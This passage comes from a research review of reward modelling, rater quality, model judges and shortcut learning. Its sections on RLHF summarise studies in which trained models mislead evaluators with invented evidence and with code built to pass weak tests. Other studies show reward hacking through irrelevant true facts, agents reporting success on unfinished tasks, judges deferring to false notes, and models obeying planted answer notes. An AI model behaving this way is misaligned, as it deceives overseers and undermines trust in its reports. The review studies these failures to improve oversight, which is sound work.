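Test tasks work only if the developer knows the right answers to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data often have no such answers, and that it is unclear how much the final model improves with better labels.

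### Hard to judge because the difference is hidden

At q = 0.5, the votes look exactly like a tie between two equally good answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Xing models the votes as follows:

> ln(A's wins ÷ B's wins) = default + attention × (true quality of A − true quality of B)

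The default covers habits such as picking the first answer or the better-formatted one. Attention is low when raters would need a lot of effort to see the difference. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, a Bradley-Terry model recovers the true ranking.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even if most raters judge every pair correctly. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is the best and C the worst. A's advantages are hard to see, so it beats each of the others only 52.5% of the time, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds. B's advantage over C is easier to see, so B beats C 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5.

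No set of scores fits all three results. If A is 0.1 above B and B is 0.5 above C, then A should be 0.6 above C, but the third result puts it only 0.1 above. The best compromise puts A about 0.27 above C and B about 0.33 above C, so the reward model ranks B first.

Xing also found more of these inconsistencies than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could differences in taste among voters.

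### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They used small open models that newer ones have long since replaced, and two tasks:

- **Questions about a long passage.** The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them.
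- **Programming problems.** Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on untimed human judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They note that such votes often come from untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on each. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

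After training, people approved of the answers more often, but correctness barely changed:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Human error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

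The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half of the time, which is worse than chance.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests. Passing a few simple tests had been reasonable evidence of a correct program until training rewarded it. Phone habits in Kenya likewise became less reliable evidence when people earned money for changing them.

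Wen and colleagues held the time limits fixed, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of time. It does rule out a drop in effort, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

The first row of the table also suggests that hurry isn't the whole explanation. That reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, about the same as with Chatbot Arena votes. People with unlimited time may still not have checked carefully, and the two sets of judgments differed in other ways, but allowing more time is evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

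When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, regardless of why it was flawed.

### Experiments that changed time or access

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had, though its tasks were different. People with enough time were better at judging relevance and trustworthiness. Among them, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, and those without one scored 44.3%. The difference is modest, but it suggests that people don't always use extra time to check for themselves.

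*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an experiment in which only some participants saw a timer. With or without the timer, people overrelied on the AI more often in the "AI-before" condition than in the "AI-after" condition, so overreliance did not require time pressure.

Access to sources also seems to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who received search results and evidence judged factual claims more accurately, while most other kinds of AI assistance made no significant difference.

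These experiments make it plausible that hurried raters produce worse labels. They don't show how much a reward model would change with better labels, because none of them involved training a reward model on labels collected under different conditions.

### How much length and style matter

People seem to have a mild preference for longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) found a slight preference in human raters and a slightly weaker one in language models acting as judges. Longer answers may often be better, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

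Relying on other easily observed cues is harder to defend. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were more easily persuaded by flawed arguments when a label said that a human had written them, with or without AI assistance.

*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model, to score five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts. The highest-scoring answers were on average only 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length were unrelated to score. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores, and some of that may reflect real differences in quality.

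This is good evidence that length didn't dominate the scores. But the answers all came from one language model and were long, averaging about 5,000 characters. The results might differ if a short correct answer were compared with a long wrong one.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that reward models don't rely heavily on style. The researchers built pairs of answers in which one met a particular user's needs and the other didn't. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as sentence length and common function words, picked the right answer at most 65% of the time. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

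The paraphrasing result is stronger evidence than the style classifier result. The classifier's 65% accuracy isn't clearly worse than that of the six reward models, which were right only 60–68% of the time before paraphrasing. The paraphrasing test shows directly that the models didn't depend on particular wording. It is weaker evidence about length or layout, which a paraphrase may leave mostly unchanged. The rejected answers were also mostly accurate, so the benchmark doesn't test whether good style can make up for a factual error.

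Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested formatting separately. They created 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown with headings and bullet points and the other in plain text. They used these pairs to find the internal signals in a reward model that respond to formatting, then switched off the ten strongest.

This raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark where the better answer can have the less attractive style. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

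These results are compatible because a reward model can rely on style without losing much accuracy if the better answer usually has the better style too. The reliance becomes visible only when style and quality conflict. RLHF creates such conflicts because it optimizes for whatever raises the score.

### Correcting one bias can increase another

The obvious remedy for a preference for length is to charge for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a version of the reward model that Yin and colleagues used, and subtracted points for every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. They compared three sizes of penalty, including zero, with four training runs for each. These are the results for no penalty and the largest one:

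| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

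Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. So when length is penalized, a chatbot can recover some of the lost reward by sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

Part of the experiment's result may have a simpler explanation. Leaving out expressions of doubt saves tokens, so a length penalty would encourage it even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy directly. Repeating the training with a reward model that gives no credit for confidence could test this explanation.

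The change isn't always toward confidence. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which they were at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but it had no significant effect on flattery in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One of them reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general prompts, but a correlation near zero across all prompts can hide a bias within each one. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On math problems, all five still favored longer answers.

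Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another. The outcome depends on answers the chatbot writes after training, which aren't in the set. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different chatbots, or to select the best of their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

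### Three causes that look alike

A reward model may favor longer answers because raters didn't check for correctness, because longer answers in the training data really were better, or because length is easier to learn than correctness. The third explanation, a difference in availability, could apply even if every label were right.

The first two can produce identical votes. Suppose that longer answers win 70% of comparisons in two datasets:

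- In the first, raters always check, and the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs.
- In the second, the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs, and raters check 60% of the time. The longer answer wins whenever it is correct and in 40% of the other pairs, so it wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time.

A reward model whose only input was length would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 in both cases. In the first dataset this is the best use of that input, but in the second it is a mistake learned from the raters. Experts could tell the datasets apart by carefully rechecking a sample, because they would agree with every label in the first dataset and with 80% of those in the second.

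Xing proves more generally that votes alone, however many, can't separate true quality from raters' attention and default habits. Records of how long raters took or where they looked can provide some of the missing information.

The third cause is the hardest to isolate. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models trained to predict whether solutions to math problems were correct, so hurried preference votes can't explain the results. Removing the problem had little effect on the scores the models gave solutions. When one reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution.

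The problem was freely available to the reward model, but removing it changed the scores little. Changing the numbers in the problem affected the scores much more, so the model didn't ignore it entirely. These results don't establish that the model relied on an easy feature over a better one, because coherent solutions may usually be correct in the training data, which would be the second cause.

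Comparing different models trained on the same data is more informative. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared two language models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They identified ten surface patterns that went with particular labels, such as negative words with contradictions. They then edited each pattern out of the sentences while preserving the relationship between them, and checked whether each model's prediction changed. One model relied on nine of the ten patterns and the other on six. Both had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

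Ravuru and Srivastava also found surface patterns in data used to evaluate reward models, but they didn't test whether any reward model relies on them.

An experiment could separate all three causes by training reward models on different versions of the same data and measuring how much each score changes when someone pads an answer without adding content:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
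|---|---|---|
| Raters didn't check | Have the same raters judge the same pairs with more time | The reward for padding shrinks |
| Length and quality go together | Keep accurate labels, but make the longer answer correct in exactly half of the pairs | The reward for padding shrinks further |
| Length is easier to learn | Keep accurate labels and balanced pairs, and train several kinds of model | Some reward for padding remains, and its size depends on the model |

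The order matters because balancing the pairs doesn't help much if the labels are still wrong. In the second dataset above, length and correctness were already unrelated, and raters still preferred the longer answer 70% of the time.

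## Giving evaluators tools that make checking cheap

Raters can be brought to check answers properly by giving them more time or by making each check faster, for example by cutting it from ten minutes to one. A search engine or a code interpreter can do part of the checking, a written critique can show a rater where to look, and an automatic test can replace the rater.

Much recent work concerns *model judges*, language models that grade or compare other models' answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title term for a judge that runs explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting a file, and bases its verdict on the results. Only reading the answers takes less work, but a judge that does this may, like a hurried rater, judge by style.

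More accurate verdicts don't guarantee a better chatbot, because training can exploit errors that rarely appear when the judge is tested. The stronger evidence therefore comes from studies that trained a model on the verdicts and measured how its answers changed.

### Search and code for model judges

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave tools to judges that pick the better of two answers. Their system works in three steps:

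1. A language model reads each answer and decides which tools would help, if any. If none would, the original judge decides.
2. The chosen tools run. The fact checker splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for each. The code tool runs the program and can write extra tests for it. A third tool checks calculations.
3. The model sees the results alongside both answers and picks one.

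The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the right answer with two different prompts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

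The most striking result was in programming, where the judge without tools did worse than chance because it tended to prefer a wrong program written by GPT-4 to a correct existing solution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models may favor text resembling their own output. Running the programs gave the judge better evidence of which one was correct.

On factual answers, the prompt mattered almost as much as the tools. The detailed prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, raised accuracy by 15 points without any searching, and adding tools to it raised accuracy by only two more. A designer who compared the tools only with the simple prompt would overestimate how much searching helps.

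Searching also costs money. The fact checker can make up to three searches per claim, so comparing two answers with 20 claims each could take 120 searches. At the 0.5 to 1.4 cents per search mentioned earlier, that is $0.60 to $1.68 per comparison, not counting the cost of running the model.

### Tools that judges misuse or ignore

On simple programming problems, GPT-4-style judges were already right more than 97% of the time, and the tools lowered their accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the code pipeline caused the drop. By the rule for acquiring a feature, a check adds little when the signal the judge already has is nearly always right, and it does harm if the judge trusts a faulty result.

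Findeis and colleagues examined 30 cases outside the tools' intended subjects in which the system had used a tool and picked the wrong answer. Nine of these errors came from choosing a tool that didn't suit the task. For example, the system sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal.

Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the three-step procedure also did not notably improve its accuracy on any of four datasets, and the model often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The gains in the table therefore come from the whole procedure, including its prompts, not just from the tools.

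Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and trained the model to overcome it. The table shows how often it picked the better of two answers:

| Task | No tool | Code tool, no extra training | Code tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (PPE Correctness) | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
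| Following instructions (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Programming (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |

The training used about 26,000 comparisons. A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the judge's code ran without errors and the judge used the tool at most three times. Otherwise, the verdict earned a tenth of the reward. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge got the full reward only if it did not use the tool, which gave it a reason to learn when checking was unnecessary.

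One test case asks for a letter in capitals that uses "O" at least 40 times. The untrained model counted by reading and found 23 in one answer and 20 in the other. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that only the first answer was entirely in capitals.

To check whether training alone had produced these gains, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with the tool switched off. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the other was slightly better on chat and safety. The tool didn't slow judging, partly because they had favored short solutions with few tool calls when selecting training examples.

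A judge that uses tools may also need fewer human labels. *RewardHarness* (2026) describes a system that builds its own library of tools and calibrates it on about 100 human preferences, while the conventional approach trains a reward model on more than 100,000.

Findeis and colleagues measured only verdicts. Xu and colleagues also used their judge to choose the best of several answers. On difficult math and programming problems, its choices were right 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more often than those of a strong judge without tools. This would give users better answers without improving the model that writes them. The researchers leave training the model on the judge's verdicts to future work.

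### Written critiques and false notes

A critique lists possible errors for a human rater to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a well-known early example from 2024, commented on code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers generally did better with its help, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

To see why invented bugs matter, suppose that 50 of 100 programs are wrong, a full check takes ten minutes, and checking one reported bug takes one minute. The critic reports a real bug in 80% of the wrong programs and an invented one in 30% of the correct ones.

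- Raters who fully check every program spend 1,000 minutes and catch all 50 wrong programs.
- Raters who check only the reported bugs spend 55 minutes. They catch 40 wrong programs and, if they recognize the imaginary bugs, reject no correct ones.
- Raters who believe every report spend almost no time. They catch the same 40 wrong programs but also reject 15 correct ones.

For raters who don't check it, the critique is itself a cheap correlate of a wrong program.

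Search results and evidence helped human fact-checkers in the 2025 study described earlier, so a critique is probably most useful when it points to something the rater can verify quickly.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how a wrong note affects model judges that have tools. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without a note, then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

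The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a hedged remark from someone who said they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10% of them.

Some judges stopped investigating as soon as they found something that agreed with the note, and some invented support for it. But in 67–75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in the study investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note anyway. Easier checking doesn't help when a judge ignores the result, as one did when it confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and still failed the agent.

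In a related test, a note telling the judge that an error was present had far more effect than one asking it to check for an error. This suggests that critiques should indicate where to look without giving a verdict, although Brown and colleagues did not test human raters. Simple countermeasures made the judges less suggestible but also made them ignore some correct notes.

### Automatic checks as rewards

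For some tasks, a computer can do all the checking. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For a math problem, the computer can compare the final answer with a stored solution. Each check takes almost no effort, but someone has to write the tests or solve the problem beforehand.

Such checks can be more reliable than a language-model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two on 120 attempts by agents to complete tasks in ordinary software. Checks written in code matched human verdicts on 113 attempts, and the judge matched them on 95. The code reads the exact state of the application, while the judge has to infer it from screenshots, where a near miss can look like success.

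Stored answers can be wrong too. Findeis and colleagues compared their set of 116 hard math problems with publicly reported errors and found two incorrect answers in the key. They then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no other errors.

Long factual answers have no answer key, but a computer can check them for contradictions with published sources. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this check as a reward. For each training question, they downloaded up to ten web pages in advance. A language model then compared the chatbot's whole answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

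They trained copies of Qwen3-8B with this reward and with a more conventional one, in which a judge without sources rated overall quality from 0 to 10:

| Reward used in training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Score for general helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Check against web pages | 37.5% | 53.9 |

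The evaluator's tool changed how the trained model behaved, which is stronger evidence than a gain in judge accuracy would be. But the two evaluators also assessed different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. The judge rated general quality, and in one example correcting a factual error raised its score by only 0.1. A judge told to look only for errors might have done better even without sources.

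The trained model made fewer errors mainly by leaving out doubtful claims. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know."

### True statements about the wrong subject

When passing an automatic check is easier than doing the task, the check can become another correlate that a system learns instead of the task. Training got the programs described earlier to pass two simple tests but did not make them correct more often. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for factual answers.

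They trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from VeriScore, a method that splits an answer into claims and checks each against Google search results. To see whether the answers had become more helpful, they had GPT-4o compare them with the original model's answers. A figure below 50% in the last column means the answers got worse.

| What the reward counted | Claims supported by search | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
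|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of claims supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims supported, plus a judge's comparison with the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The answers in the third row had the highest number and share of supported claims in the table, yet GPT-4o preferred them least. The model that wrote them had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

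Adding the judge's comparison to the reward fixed most of the problem and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The comparison is cheap, so cost doesn't explain why a designer would leave it out. The reward relies on an automatic fact check because human checks are expensive. A human check costs an estimated $4 per answer, and training on about 4,000 questions with four answers each would require 16,000 checks, or $64,000. Cost is also why the researchers had no people confirm GPT-4o's preferences.

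The automatic check was also too slow at first. At two minutes per answer, 16,000 checks run one after another would take 22 days. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and cut the time per answer to under five seconds, or about 22 hours in total, but the checking alone used 32 high-end graphics processors.

Designers therefore have a reason to look for a check that takes even fewer resources. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist prepared in advance and a second model that predicts whether a claim is true. That prediction replaces the search, which itself replaced a human check, so a chatbot trained on it may find new ways to score well without being right. The final evaluation still uses retrieved sources, so it should catch some of these failures.

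The single pass-or-fail reward is harder to exploit with irrelevant facts, because extra claims earn nothing and each could contain an error. But a chatbot can also earn the reward by saying very little. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty for departing from the original model too weak, the chatbot wrote short, uninformative answers that contained few errors.

### Checking by hand when no test exists

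Many tasks have no answer key or simple test. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers, including for open-ended tasks that no fixed rule can check. Each recording contains the agent's screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and some run to 100 steps. The researchers wanted reliable labels for whether the agent had succeeded, which they could then use to test model judges.

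Three annotators independently reviewed each of 1,128 recordings from beginning to end and wrote down their reasons. They agreed on 75%. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and either settled on a label or discarded the recording. The final set has 1,019 recordings.

Labeling and rechecking took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each recording kept, not counting the time spent writing and screening some 1,500 candidate tasks. Even so, when the researchers re-examined 373 difficult candidates, they found 18 with the wrong label.

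They then tested 27 model judges, which saw the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning but had no tools. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time. On 284 especially hard recordings it agreed only 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that always answered "fail". In about two-thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as a success.

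Judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the text of its actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Some of this reliance is justified, because the text records things that the last few screenshots don't show. But it also makes judges likely to accept an agent's incorrect report of success. The judges received the text and the screenshots together, so the effort of obtaining them can't explain why the judges relied so much more on the text.

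Training an agent requires far more verdicts than people could provide. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest training run needs 51,200, which would take people about 40,000 hours at 47 minutes each. Using GPT-5.5, one of the most accurate judges in the study, would cost about $2,300. Using OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge that the researchers trained, would cost about $68.

The small judge learned from verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, without new human labels. On the hard recordings it caught 57.6% of the failures, compared with 14.1% for the same model before training and 67.7% for GPT-5.5. It would still reward more than four in ten of the most convincing failures. Sun and colleagues have not trained an agent with it, so nobody yet knows whether such an agent would get better at finishing tasks or at appearing to finish them.

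## Experiments in which every feature is free

Some model judges relied on an agent's account of its work even though they also had its screenshots. Controlled experiments can test for such preferences more directly by including every feature in every input, so that a preference can't be explained by some features being harder to observe. Other experiments test whether causal features remain more predictive than correlates when conditions change, since the expectation that they do is much of the reason for worrying about easily observed correlates.

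### A better feature and an easier one

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which they controlled both how well a feature predicts the answer and how easy it is to extract. Each case belongs to one of two classes and has two numerical features, core and shortcut, that tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's *predictivity* is the chance that its sign matches the class. The core feature's predictivity was 90%, and the shortcut feature's was usually lower.

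The network received the two numbers only as a combined list of 100 numbers. To make this list, the researchers multiplied each of the two numbers by a scale factor, spread each result over 100 entries in its own random pattern, and added the two lists. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available because the feature then accounts for more of the variation in the input. It adds no information, since simple arithmetic can recover both features from the sum. In other runs, the researchers made the core feature less available by passing it through several layers of random transformations, which the network had to undo.

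They then tested each network on 900 cases covering the whole range of both features, so that the two features pointed to different classes in half of the cases. A network's reliance on the shortcut is roughly the share of these conflicts in which it follows the shortcut, minus the share in which it follows the core feature. *Shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. For example, a network that follows the shortcut in 70% of conflicts has a reliance of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If the optimal classifier follows the shortcut in 45%, its reliance is −0.10, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.50.

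When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale factor. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. One network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had almost no bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

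A mathematical analysis of simplified networks gave the same pattern. Hermann and colleagues proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scale. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of:

> scale factor × average value of the feature in the positive class

That average is 1.28 for a feature with 90% predictivity and 1.04 for one with 85%. The network is therefore more sensitive to the 85% feature once its scale factor is about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The result depends on several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference. In practice, a visible bias might require a much larger difference in scale.

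### Pictures, news articles and larger models

The same thing happens with images. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square, in which the color of each shape was one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased toward the circle's color when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when the square's color was more predictive.

They also used photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird itself indicated the right answer 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures where bird and background didn't match fell much more than the optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background gray reduced the problem. A designer can therefore sometimes get a model to use better information by making it easier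 to extract, even when that information was already free to observe.

More powerful models are not necessarily less biased. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a collection of real and fake news in which no publisher has articles of both kinds, so a model can get the right answers by recognizing each publisher's style. A pretrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, ranked articles similar to its training data almost perfectly. When style stopped predicting the answer, its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as a simple linear model's. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which used artificial puzzles, transformers were less affected than simpler networks by unreliable features but more affected by features that were hard to extract.

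The way a network is trained also affects which features it relies on. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used pictures of colored digits and found that a network learned the color early in training and the digit only later. Updating the network on fewer pictures at a time reduced its bias toward color. The number of pictures per update doesn't change which features are available to the network or the cost of observing them.

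Outside such experiments, predictivity and availability are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that availability, by a different measure, rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the right answer. A commonly used shortcut may therefore be easy to learn partly because it is usually right.

### Language models that followed a note

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) tested whether language models come to rely on a note that reveals the answer. They trained three open models on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA. The note "(Reward: 5)" always followed the correct option, and "(Reward: 0)" followed the others. Every training answer was correct, so a model could do equally well by working out the answer or by following the note.

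The researchers then moved the high-reward note to a wrong option and counted how often each model chose that option. To check whether the word "reward" mattered, they repeated the training with other words, including the made-up "Florp".

| Training and test | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with "Reward" notes: followed a misleading note | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
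| Trained with "Florp" notes: followed a misleading note | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Trained without notes: followed a misleading "Reward" note | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Trained with notes: right answers when there was no note | 78% | 78% | 72% |

The last row averages models trained with four different words. These models could still answer most questions without a note, but their accuracy was close to zero when the note was wrong. A developer who tested them only without notes would have seen little sign of this problem.

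Jia and Wu also varied how often the note was right during training while keeping the training answers correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed misleading notes 5.3% of the time after training with notes that were right half of the time, and 94.6% of the time after training with notes that were always right. In one training run, its accuracy with a misleading note was 89.6% after the first kind of training and 2.8% after the second. Without any note, its average accuracy differed less, at 91.0% after the first kind and 86.0% after the second.

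On grade-school math problems, reliable notes also damaged the models' ability to answer without them. The ranges below cover the same three models:

| How often the note was right in training | Right answers when there was no note |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81–87% |
| 90% | 67–81% |
| 95% | 62–71% |
| 98% | 53–61% |
| 100% | 32–41% |

The researchers cannot explain why this happened on the math problems but not on the other two sets. The questions, the format of the notes and the training settings all differed.

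### How much of this was a mistake

A model should follow the note if the note is more reliable than the model's own answer, as with the more accurate test in the two-signal example. If the note's errors are unrelated to the model's, a model that is right 85% of the time by itself should follow a 90% reliable note when the two disagree, but not an 80% reliable one.

On the math problems, the models' tendency to follow the note reached about half its full strength when the note was right 86–94% of the time. That is close to the point where the note became more reliable than the models, which were right 81–87% of the time after training with the least reliable notes. Following the note at that point therefore looks fairly sensible, although Jia and Wu did not test whether the models followed it for this reason. The loss of accuracy without a note is harder to justify, because a system can make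 good use of a reliable note without getting worse at arithmetic.

If a model always follows the note, the damage depends on how often the note is wrong. A model that would be right 78% of the time by itself does better by following the note as long as the note is wrong in fewer than 22% of future cases. The note's error rate could easily exceed that if somebody deliberately placed it on wrong options.

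A small number of notes may be enough to create the problem. In one test, 61 of the 6,000 training questions (about 1%) had notes. Gemma's accuracy with a misleading note was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a version trained without notes. When 10% of the training questions had notes, accuracy was 8.0%. The differences are approximate because each figure comes from a single training run and the version trained without notes was tested on a larger set of questions. Telling the models to ignore the notes barely helped. Qwen3 still followed them on 97% of questions, and Gemma on all of them.

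The models were small, and the notes were artificial. Some of the tendency to follow notes may also have existed before the models were trained with them. A version of Qwen3 trained only on general instructions followed misleading notes 59.7% of the time, so training on ordinary questions may suppress a tendency that training with notes leaves in place. The experiment doesn't show how common such notes are in real training data.

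Making a feature free therefore doesn't ensure that a model uses it. The model always received the question, but nothing in its training favored using the question over the note. This may also explain some reward models' preference for formatting. A remedy has to change what the model learns, for example by removing the note or adding cases where the note is wrong.

Photographs that break a misleading correlation can be hard to find. *Active Learning of Robust Models* explains that a classifier trained on a few labeled photographs may learn to recognize birds by their background, and then confidently misclassify a water bird on land. If experts label only the pictures the classifier is unsure about, they may never label that one.

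### Whether causal features hold up better

In the study of 16 tasks described at the beginning, Nastl and Hardt compared models that had every feature with models restricted to causal features, a restriction a designer might want if a model can easily learn the wrong feature. The models with every feature were more accurate on both familiar and new groups.

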